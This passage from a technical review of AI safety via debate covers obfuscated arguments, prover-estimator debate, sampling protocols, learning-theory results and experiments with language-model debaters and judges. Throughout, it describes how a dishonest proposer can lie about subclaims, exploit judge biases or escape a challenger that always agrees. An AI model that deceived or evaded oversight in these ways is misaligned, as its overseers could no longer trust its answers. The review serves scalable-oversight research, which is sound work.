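Completeness means that if an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, it secures a payoff close to K against an estimator of any size. Soundness means that for each prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most K times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. Soundness holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or has subclaims that nobody can answer.

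Stability therefore preserves proposer competitiveness. Without it, the estimator can treat a true but fragile argument like an obfuscated one, and an honest prover receives almost no reward.

The paper describes stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety. This is correct if developers monitor the prover's average payoff and abandon the system when it is too low. But it doesn't justify trusting the system's answers to questions that lack stable arguments, because a prover that receives zero payoff whether or not its answer is correct has no incentive to answer correctly.

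Even stable arguments give a weak training signal. In the three-round example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, K is at most about 1.7% of the final round's stake. Keeping wrong answers below 5% under this protocol's general bound requires ε = 0.01, and training has to come within εK of equilibrium, which is less than 0.02% of that stake.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented under the forum summary. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for debate. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to do this without ignoring long honest arguments, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her original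 post.

Barnes hoped that obfuscation might be rare in practice, perhaps because it is harder to construct than her recipe suggests, or because debaters who know something can usually find a compact and stable argument for it. She thought the honest debaters in her trials might have done better by drawing on more independent lines of evidence. She also hoped that a better protocol might separate cases where the debaters could quickly tell which branch of an argument contains a flaw from cases where they could not. An honest argument of the first kind could then win even if it was long and fragile.

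Irving agreed with her. He hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, was less willing to concede the point. He suggested that the result should significantly change the views of people who had not already thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem.

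They can both be right. If failures of challenger competitiveness are the more dangerous kind, turning them into failures of proposer competitiveness is progress. But we still wouldn't know how many questions debate can answer. If 40% of questions have no stable argument, α is at least about 0.4. The limit on bad actions is then 46%, even with β = 0.05 and η = 0.02.

When another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to anything with many parts that all have to hold, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. She was referring to the 2025 definition, which required an error to shrink on its way up to the conclusion. The corrected definition allows an error to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but a long proof is still very unstable.

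Pfau offered a less obvious case in which two debaters have read a textbook, and a judge who has not read it must decide whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The dishonest debater can invent a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in this case.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 version of the paper described a method for making arguments stable. If each human judgment in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, the prover can replace the judgment with a majority vote, and take further votes at each level above. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The researchers cautioned that asking the judge about the evidence is not enough to confirm that it is independent, and they left open how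 else to establish this.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, examines what happens when errors in the evidence are not independent. Suppose each of 99 pieces of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10²⁴. But if all the pieces rely on one flawed source, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Adding evidence from the same source does not lower that rate, and someone who checks pieces one at a time finds the same 10% error rate in both cases.

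That much of the post's mathematics is correct, but the post is wrong to call this the worst case. Suppose the shared flaw occurs 19.8% of the time and makes a random 50 of the 99 pieces wrong. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 19.8% of the time. That is the maximum, since at least 50 pieces must be wrong whenever the majority is.

The corrected definition of stability already covers this case because it doesn't restrict which errors occur together. A unanimous vote of 99 pieces has ρ = 99/50 = 1.98, the factor by which 10% grew to 19.8%. So an honest prover no longer needs errors to be independent to show that its argument is stable.

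The drawback is that voting no longer guarantees that errors shrink. Suppose human judges misjudge 1% of the claims at the bottom of a three-level argument, and at each level 66 of 99 subclaims support the conclusion. If the mistakes fall in the worst possible places, the final conclusion could be wrong 58% of the time. Justifying a lower figure would require knowing how human errors are related.

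People's biases can cause related errors. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who rate any gloomy claim as improbable. A prover could choose subclaims that trigger this bias, forcing the estimator to either disagree with the judges in the final round or contradict its own earlier estimates. Irving replied that such a bias might lead to a wrong answer even if people worked through the whole argument without a debate. He wrote that finding protocols that resist some of these errors is a big open issue.

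### Sampling a subclaim

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol applies to the same class of stable arguments but is much simpler. Alice, the proposer, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob, the challenger, shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and she has to defend it in the same way. At the last step, a human judges one claim.

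In the main example, the debaters dispute whether a statistical assumption in an AI agent's social science paper is justified. People would accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If there is in fact no majority, at most 49 qualify, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just above one in four, of finding a paper she lied about.

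Suppose each paper in turn rests on 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance at each of the three levels, so his chance of ending a run on a false claim is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. After 191 runs, he has a 95% chance of having caught Alice at least once, and people have judged only 191 claims.

The result depends heavily on how comfortable the majority is. The table assumes the same numbers at every level.

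| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | Chance of hitting a lie at one level | Chance over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 1 in 162 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 51% | 1 in 8 |

With 50 supporting papers, one lie could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to check nearly everything. The sensitivity rule protects him from such arguments. If the debaters agree on a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers.

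### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning from majority votes to any rule for combining subclaims. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions. In the example, giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 achieves the smallest total, 66/17, or about 3.9. When a conclusion needs all 99 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 99.

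Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her lies would reverse it, so the lies form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most the agreed limit ρ. Bob therefore picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and picks one at every level of a d-level debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

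This quantity equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. The estimator can cast the most doubt on a true conclusion by spreading its doubts as thinly as possible over the sensitive blocks, and Bob has the best chance of catching a lie if he finds the weights that make this spreading hardest. These are dual forms of one optimisation problem, so they have the same optimal value.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not judge whether they are true, so Alice gains nothing from being a much stronger model. This is a large advantage over prover-estimator debate, where the estimator has to match what the prover knows.

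### Honesty on every question

An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run, so α is zero. In a single run of the three-level example, β can be as high as 63/64, and with η = 0.02 the general formula gives no limit on wrong answers. If Alice has to win all 191 runs, α is still zero, β falls to 0.05, and the formula limits wrong answers to 4.2%.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. It is exactly dominant for Alice, since no other strategy can beat one that always wins, and approximately dominant for Bob. If Bob knew which papers Alice tends to lie about, he could check those directly instead of sampling. But sampling, which doesn't require him to study her habits, already catches a false claim in 95% of 191-run debates, so he could gain at most five percentage points. Prover-estimator debate provides only the Stackelberg condition.

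The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the estimator's probabilities only have to be good on average. Bob catches a false answer with the same minimum probability on every question, including those Alice selects because they are hard.

Honesty is no longer Alice's best strategy when the truth lacks a stable argument. Suppose her claim is true but only 60 papers support it. With a limit of 4, she loses at once if she admits this. If she pretends that six more papers support it, Bob has to sample one of those six and then trace the lie to the bottom of the argument, and she survives all 191 runs about 31% of the time. Raising the limit to 6 would let her be honest, but the debaters would then need 646 runs for the same 95% chance of catching a false claim. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation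 needed to verify them.

Perfect completeness also assumes that Alice never makes a mistake. If her answer to a bottom-level claim differs from the human's 1% of the time, independently in each run, she has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs. α would then be 0.85, and the limit on wrong answers would rise from 4.2% to 94%. If she made one mistake in 10,000, the limit would be about 6%. The judge could allow a few losses, but a liar might lose only one run in 64, so honest mistakes have to be much rarer than that for the judge to tell an honest debater from a liar.

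The judge must do more than check the last claim. All parties must agree at the start on how subclaims combine, and people must be able to confirm that a proposed breakdown of a claim is valid. If most of the published papers share a mistake, an honest Alice will win with a false conclusion.

### The best that any protocol can do

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol relying on black-box human judgment can do much better. Their lower bound came to 800,000 judgments in the argument with a million bottom-level claims. No matter how a judge and a cooperative challenger spread m human judgments over the bottom-level claims, some set of claims that would reverse the conclusion receives little attention. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the chance that they look at any claim in that set is at most m/ρ^d, so they need at least 0.9ρ^d judgments to be right 95% of the time.

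For the three-level example, that is 53 judgments, so the actual protocol's 191 runs are within a factor of four of the minimum. The protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that the comparison holds for the particular argument being judged, not only for the hardest arguments of that size.

Bob can solve the same problems as Alice but doesn't use this ability, so a better protocol might exploit it, or exploit Alice's computational limits. The alternative is to relax the black-box assumption. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical techniques could be adapted to human judgment, but hope for some weaker assumption about how people judge.

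### Doing without the challenger

If an argument tolerates errors, the judge may be able to check it without a challenger. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able models with proper incentives to debate, and that at least one must be truthful. They construct proofs with a single prover, who corresponds to the proposer, so the judge has to do the challenger's job.

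Their example is a long legal contract written by a language model. The contract is good only if every passage is, and reading all of it would take too much human time for one piece of training feedback. In their most efficient protocol for such tasks, the prover lists every question about the contract that needs human judgment, along with its own answers. It then commits to this list with a cryptographic hash, a short code that makes later changes detectable, and uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that the answers lead to the claimed result. The judge picks a few entries at random and asks people whether the answers are right.

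Randomly checking the human answers works only if the calculation based on them is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers change. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must then be wrong. With ε = 0.1, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer, however long the list is. With ε = 0.01, the judge needs 299 checks for the same chance. If one bad passage makes a whole contract bad, the calculation that evaluates the contract is not robust at all unless several independent questions cover each passage.

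Chen and colleagues need a condition like this because other researchers proved in 2025 that no single-prover proof can work efficiently for every calculation that consults a black box. The hash also limits the guarantee to provers that cannot break the cryptography. Another version of the protocol works against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds and more human judgments when some questions depend on the answers to others.

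Instead of assuming robustness, one can assume that the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. One check at a random point is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Programmers can encode a database this way, but human judgment has no known structure of this kind, and the random point would usually not correspond to any question a person could understand.

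Robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. If a calculation uses ℓ human answers and is ε-robust, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ of them. If each answer has weight 1/(εℓ), every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and the weights of all ℓ answers add up to 1/ε. So the fractional block sensitivity is at most 1/ε, as Li and colleagues point out.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose a verdict depends on one expert's answer and ignores the answers of 999 others. Its sensitivity is 1, because Bob can always check the one answer that matters. But changing that answer, a thousandth of the total, can reverse the verdict, and a judge who checks answers at random will usually miss it.

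In the three-level example, a liar has to falsify at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of the 970,299 bottom-level answers, or about 0.5%, so a judge who checks them at random needs 591 human judgments for a 95% chance of finding a lie. Bob, the challenger, needs at most 191 because he ignores the subclaims that could not have helped Alice. The single prover also has to commit to the whole calculation at the start and write out all 970,299 answers, whereas Alice breaks down only the claims that Bob samples, which produces 297 subclaims in each run.

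## Learning theory: whether debaters can learn the strategies that proofs assume

Even where a proof shows that a winning strategy exists, debaters still have to find it in training, using only the judge's verdicts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that those verdicts may carry very little information.

In the three-level argument with 99 subclaims under each claim, a challenger that picks subclaims at random will trace a single flaw to the bottom level about once in 970,299 debates. Until then, training has no successful refutation to reinforce. The challenger needs far fewer debates when the argument is stable, about 59 if 66 of the 99 subclaims support each conclusion.

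In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Tosca Lechner, Vinayak Pathak, Sivan Sabato and Ruth Urner argue that learning should be central to the theory of debate. They doubt that even a superhuman AI will solve the hardest cases of the problems in the complexity proofs. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An AI's advantage over its judge may therefore come mostly from what it has learned.

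### An unknown judge

Lechner and colleagues call the challenger the Responder and the judge the verifier. The judge follows a fixed rule under which every right answer has a defence that no reply can defeat, and every defence of a wrong answer has a reply that defeats it. If the debaters knew this rule, α and β would both be zero, but they know only a set of possible rules that includes it.

In each round, the debaters get a new question and the proposer names one of two answers. The debaters exchange arguments and see the verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer. The verdict can mislead them, since the proposer may lose with a right answer that it defends badly or win with a wrong one that the challenger fails to refute. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer was wrong, even if the challenger refuted it.

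### Mistakes and regret

A round is irrefutable if the proposer names the right answer and defends it so well that no reply could change the verdict. If U of T rounds are irrefutable, there are at most T − U mistakes, because irrefutable rounds contain none.

Regret is the shortfall from the best a player could have done. A proposer that knew the judge's rule would never lose, so the proposer's regret is its number of losses, L_P. The challenger was bound to lose the irrefutable rounds, so if it lost L_C rounds in total, its regret is L_C − U. Exactly one debater loses each round, which means that L_P + L_C = T. Therefore

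mistakes ≤ T − U = L_P + (L_C − U) = proposer's regret + challenger's regret.

For example, suppose the proposer loses 30 of 1,000 rounds and 900 rounds are irrefutable. The challenger loses 970 rounds, 70 more than it had to, so its regret is 70. The proposer makes at most 100 mistakes, and possibly fewer, because in some of the 100 refutable rounds it may have had the right answer but a weak argument.

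Low regret is a version of the two competitiveness assumptions for debaters that are still learning. The proposer has low regret if it has learned to defend right answers, and the challenger has low regret if it wins nearly every round it could have won. If each debater's regret grows as 3√T over T rounds, the mistake rate is at most 60% after 100 rounds, 6% after 10,000 and 0.6% after a million.

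As with the equilibrium bound, the challenger's failures are harder to detect than the proposer's. Developers can count the proposer's losses, but to measure the challenger's regret they would need to know which of the proposer's wins were irrefutable.

### A challenger that always agrees

In earlier theory, each debater tries to win as often as possible. Lechner and colleagues point out that this goal doesn't help the challenger choose a strategy if strategies are rated by their worst case. In the worst case, the proposer is irrefutable in every round, so the challenger loses every round whatever it does. A challenger that always agrees with the proposer is therefore rated as highly as any other.

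In their example, retold here with a trip, the proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question, whether the trip is feasible. It can show the judge one of two documents. The judge rules for the true answer after seeing the clear document, but believes whatever the challenger says after seeing the unclear one. The proposer doesn't know the true answer or which document is clear. It picks an answer and a document at random, keeps them as long as it wins, and switches to an untried combination whenever it loses.

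| Proposer's choice | If the challenger always agrees | If the challenger always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, clear document | Proposer wins | Proposer wins |
| Right answer, unclear document | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |
| Wrong answer, clear document | Proposer loses | Proposer loses |
| Wrong answer, unclear document | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |

With the agreeable challenger, a proposer that tries the last combination keeps it forever and makes a mistake in every round. The proposer starts with that combination a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. It can also switch to the last combination after losing with the third, which raises the probability of getting stuck to one third.

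A challenger that always objects has zero regret, because it wins every round it could win. Against this challenger, the proposer loses an average of 1.5 rounds before it finds the right answer and the clear document, and makes no mistakes after that. Against the agreeable challenger, it loses an average of only 0.25 rounds, so the proposer has a better record in the version that fails.

The example shows that a long run of losses could mean either that the proposals are sound or that the challenger never learned to attack bad ones. It does not show that rewarding wins will make real challengers agreeable, because a challenger that experimented with its replies would soon discover that objecting sometimes wins.

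### When cooperation learns faster

Low regret guarantees few mistakes, but sometimes no proposer can keep its regret low. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives another example, in which all but one of the questions have the answer "no", and the debaters know this. The proposer must defend "no" with one of two arguments. Only one is safe from refutation, and which one varies unpredictably from question to question. On a series of new questions, the proposer has to guess the safe argument each time, so although it always answers correctly, it loses half of its debates to a challenger that always objects.

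Each of these questions has an unbeatable defence, so α is zero as the proofs define it. But α is effectively one half for a proposer that has to guess the defence. If β and η are zero, this raises the equilibrium bound on wrong answers from zero to 50%.

The debaters don't initially know the answer to the remaining question, but the judge always rules for the true answer, whatever they argue. Debaters that cooperate to avoid mistakes learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake. An opposed proposer might instead make a new random guess each time the question comes up. If it came up in all T rounds, the proposer would be wrong about half the time, and its expected regret would be T/2. No proposer can do better in the worst case, so this one still counts as minimising its worst-case regret.

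Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case in which opposed debaters cannot learn, but their proof shows only that such debaters can minimise worst-case regret without learning. An opposed proposer could also remember the first verdict and so make at most one mistake on this question. Its worst-case regret would still be T/2 because of the other questions.

The debate learning dimension is the exact number of mistakes that an unfavourable series of questions and verdicts can force on cooperating debaters that do not randomise. Computing it involves laying out every possible run as a branching tree and tallying past mistakes under each rule the judge might still be following. The tally is necessary because the debaters never find out which of their earlier answers were wrong.

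They suggest that training cooperating debaters may be promising, but this would give up much of the protection debate is meant to provide. The cooperating challenger has to care about whether the answer is right, and developers cannot reward this directly because they do not see the mistakes either. The result is more useful as a measure of how quickly well-intentioned debaters could learn from a judge.

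### Faulty verdicts

The analysis so far assumes that the judge always applies its rule correctly. Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge whose verdict may be wrong in up to k rounds, and find that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes.

Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" only if one of 40 documents contains decisive evidence. In each round, each debater shows the judge one document, and the judge should rule "yes" if either document is decisive. Cooperating debaters can show all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" while they search, they make at most 10 mistakes, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

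If the judge may overlook the decisive document up to five times, the debaters have to show each document six times before they can rule it out. This takes 120 rounds and can lead to 60 mistakes. A cleverer strategy cannot help much, because every strategy makes at least 30 mistakes on average when the answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and the decisive document is equally likely to be any of the 40. In general, if the best debaters make d mistakes with a reliable judge, k faulty verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes. This limit also applies to opposed debaters, since it covers every way of choosing answers and arguments.

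Ordinary online learning, in which the learner hears the answer after each guess, is much less sensitive to faults. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best expected number of mistakes is k plus a term on the order of √(kd) + d, where d is again the number of mistakes that the best non-random learner makes without faults. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the learner makes 1,000 mistakes plus a term on the order of 110, while the document example with the same numbers forces at least 5,000. If someone told the debaters the answer after each round, the number of documents would not matter.

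The expected number of mistakes also has an upper bound. Cooperating debaters can run 4k copies of the best learner, answer with the majority, and give each verdict to one copy chosen at random. At most k copies ever receive a faulty verdict; call the rest uncorrupted. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those are uncorrupted, so the chosen copy is both wrong and uncorrupted with probability at least one quarter. Each uncorrupted copy makes at most d mistakes on the rounds it learns from, so such a copy is chosen at most 4kd times, and the majority makes at most 16kd mistakes in expectation.

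Faults can do harm even when they don't target the decisive evidence. In a simpler example, every question has the same answer, and the judge rules for it on three of the four possible pairs of arguments. With a reliable judge, debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a random third of verdicts always favour the wrong answer, the right answer wins only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time. The verdicts then contain no information about which answer is right, so every strategy is wrong half the time. If people had given the answer directly and been wrong a third of the time, a majority vote would have found it.

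In the equilibrium bound, a judge who gets a random 1% of verdicts wrong adds only about 0.01 to α and β. But in the document example, 100 judge faults in 10,000 rounds (also 1%) lead to at least 505 mistakes on average if every fault hides the decisive document. A human judge who repeatedly fails to see why one kind of evidence matters would make faults like these.

### Games with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies

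Other researchers assume that debaters can evaluate arguments and study how they could find an equilibrium when there are so many possible arguments. In a talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) said that a debate has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, since any sequence of sentences is a legal move. He said that none of the algorithms in his book on the subject could handle a game of that size.

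The standard approach is no-regret play. A player's external regret is how much more it would have earned in total by playing the best single strategy in every round. If both players of a repeated zero-sum game keep their average external regret close to zero, their average play is close to an equilibrium. But the usual algorithms keep a weight for every strategy, which is impossible when there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

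Theorists therefore assume that an oracle searches the strategies for the player. A pure optimisation oracle takes everything the opponent has played and returns the strategy that would have done best against it. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove that even if each call to this oracle takes only one step, solving a game with N strategies for each player can still take time on the order of √N. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, √N has 151 digits, so this oracle is not enough.

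Simply following the oracle makes a player predictable. In the passport example, a challenger that does this always uses whichever check would have won more often so far. A proposer that notices can win every debate, even though the challenger would have won half of them by sticking to either check.

A challenger choosing between two checks can keep the proposer from predicting its choice by adding a random bonus to each check's record before comparing them. It cannot do this itself for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments, so *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes a smooth optimisation oracle, which finds the best argument after adding a random bonus to every possible one. An existing algorithm, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, then achieves external regret on the order of √(T log N) over T rounds with N possible arguments, calling the oracle once per round. For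 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments, bringing average regret down to 0.05 takes roughly 280,000 rounds, leaving out constant factors.

The researchers regard an oracle as a natural model of access to an AI, but the oracle has to be very capable. It must determine how the judge would rule on every possible exchange and find the best argument. In the obfuscated argument about prime numbers, a single call to the oracle would find the block that contains a factor. Assuming such an oracle therefore removes the main obstacle to challenger competitiveness before the game starts.

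Chen and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Only the debaters could see the passage. The researchers imitated the smooth oracle by adding noise to the scores the debaters saw and sampling their replies at random. The judge chose the right answer more often with both kinds of noise than with neither (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence, because they tried three noisy versions and the models did not learn from one debate to the next. Hazan said in his talk that the algorithm was "not yet practical".

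### Good arguments hidden among the rest

Most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arguments are gibberish, and debaters might learn faster by ignoring those. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) suppose that each player has a small, unknown set of r good strategies. A good strategy earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and any other strategy earns at most ρ, a number below 1 that is unrelated to the ρ of stability.

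The algorithm starts with one arbitrary strategy and repeatedly queries the oracle for a best response to the opponent's past play. Every strategy the oracle returns is good, because any good strategy would have done better against that play than any strategy that is not good. The player adds each returned strategy to a short list and runs a standard learning algorithm on only that list.

The result is low swap regret. This stricter measure is how much the player would have gained by consistently replacing each strategy it used with another. The bound is on the order of √(Tr³ log r) and does not depend on N. A combined version also keeps external regret on the order of √(T log N) in games without a hidden set.

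Swap regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum debate, low external regret is enough to approach an equilibrium, and the older bound already provides it. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, and again ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than the older one only if r is at most 7.

What counts as a good strategy also matters. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the set of good strategies as all grammatically correct sentences, and elsewhere as relevant arguments. A fluent, relevant lie would then belong to the set, so finding the set would not help the judge tell truth from falsehood. Restricting the set to true arguments would mean assuming that any true argument beats any false one, which is a stronger claim than the one debate is supposed to rest on. The researchers acknowledge that their condition may be too restrictive outside settings like debate, and would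 like to allow an argument's value to depend on the opponent's reply, which it usually does in a debate.

Lechner and colleagues observe that both repeated-game papers assume the equilibrium answer is correct. The algorithms in those papers can bring η close to zero, but they do not reduce α or β. If the judge accepts a false argument that no reply can defeat, better learning will help the proposer find it.

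### Training by gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the weights in small steps, rather than with perfect oracles or lists of possible judges. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that gradient descent can work in a simple game. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier learns when to believe it. There is no challenger, so the verifier has to catch false claims itself.

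The equilibria depend on the order of play. If the prover commits to its strategy first, the verifier can learn to extract the truth from any informative message, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first and sees the question only afterwards, every equilibrium is a reliable protocol. If they choose simultaneously, a reliable protocol is an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover.

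Anil and colleagues then analysed a game in which the prover sees a hidden bit and sends one of several messages. One message is possible only when the bit is 1, so it proves that the answer is "yes". Gradient descent found the reliable protocol when the players chose simultaneously, and also when the verifier went first, provided that training started close enough to it. But the verifier learned from the correct answers, which would not be available for questions that call for debate.

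## Experiments with fixed debaters: when a challenger helps a judge

Most experiments on debate between language models involve no training. Researchers instruct existing models to argue in front of a judge, then compare the judge's verdicts with known answers.

An experiment like this measures how often one particular challenger fails to convince one particular judge that a wrong answer is wrong. This failure rate is not the β of the general bound, which assumes the challenger's best reply. A more skilled challenger might refute more wrong answers, so β could be lower than the measured rate. It could also be higher, because a proposer trained against the judge might learn which wrong answers survive. Untrained proposers mostly give wrong answers by mistake, and a mistake is probably easier to expose than an error the proposer has learned to defend.

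### Stories that the judge cannot read

The early experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues asked questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they had hired half of New York University's debate team. For comparison, the team introduced consultancy, in which a single debater argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

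Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate the same kind of questions. Debate again beat consultancy, with both human and AI judges. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultant got more persuasive. Michael pointed out a weakness in the comparison: the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half of all consultants are wrong, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if every consultant it doubts is wrong.

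Hiding the text from the judge favours debate because the judge then mainly lacks evidence. A lone consultant can leave out the passage that settles the question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors under consultancy in the 2023 trials arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage, though giving the judge the story would also supply it. But people who supervise an advanced AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell what follows from it.

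Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested both situations using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the three sets with a hidden article, debate also beat a judge answering alone without the article, but not a judge who could read it. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same material, and debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. More turns, or picking the best of several drafts of each speech, made little difference.

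Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only the consultant was about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the consultant's answer, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

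Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, object to comparing debate and consultancy by the judge's accuracy. They want to know how much each format rewards a model for telling the truth, and argue that accuracy measures this for debate but not for consultancy.

### A challenger that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed study of judges who can see everything. Its experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. In the puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid.

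The proposer writes a solution. The challenger, which Elasky and colleagues call the critic, examines it and says whether it agrees. Both then make speeches over two rounds, and neither sees the other's speech until the round ends. Finally, the judge, a weaker model that can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct.

Unlike the challenger in the theory, this one can win by agreeing with a correct solution, and it is instructed that it loses if it objects to one. The game is therefore not zero-sum. This matters less in a test without training, since no reward shapes the debaters' behaviour, but the general bound would not cover a system trained under these rules.

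Elasky and colleagues compared debate with three simpler formats. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution with no challenger. In the second format, the judge sees only the solution, and in the third, the judge also sees the challenger's opening statement. Consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in the earlier studies because the proposer never has to defend an answer it rejects.

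The results depended heavily on the choice of problems. In an earlier trial on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges endorsed 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues blamed the benchmark, and an automated review later found faults in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One test required three files with the same name, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote code that gave the files different names, and the judge rightly accepted it, but the test marked it wrong. Errors like this make a correct verdict count as a failure of the challenger.

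### Scoring the judge

The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems. A judge that accepted every puzzle solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.5% of the time without catching a mistake. Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts by macro-F1 to avoid rewarding such a judge.

The F1 score for the verdict "correct" is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of solutions the judge called correct that really were, and the share of correct solutions that the judge called correct. The score is low if either proportion is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that accepts everything gets 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

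Macro-F1 has its own bias. On the same puzzle solutions, a judge that tossed a fair coin would score about 0.49, while one that accepted a random 90% would score 0.44. Debate could therefore raise a judge's score by a few points just by making it reject solutions more often. It is safer to look at false acceptances and false rejections separately, which the reported error counts allow.

The table gives the percentage of good answers the judge accepted and the percentage of bad answers it rejected. The last column gives the percentage of bad answers the challenger objected to. In each row, the first model debates and the second judges.

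| Models | Good accepted, consultancy | Good accepted, debate | Bad rejected, consultancy | Bad rejected, debate | Challenger objected to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
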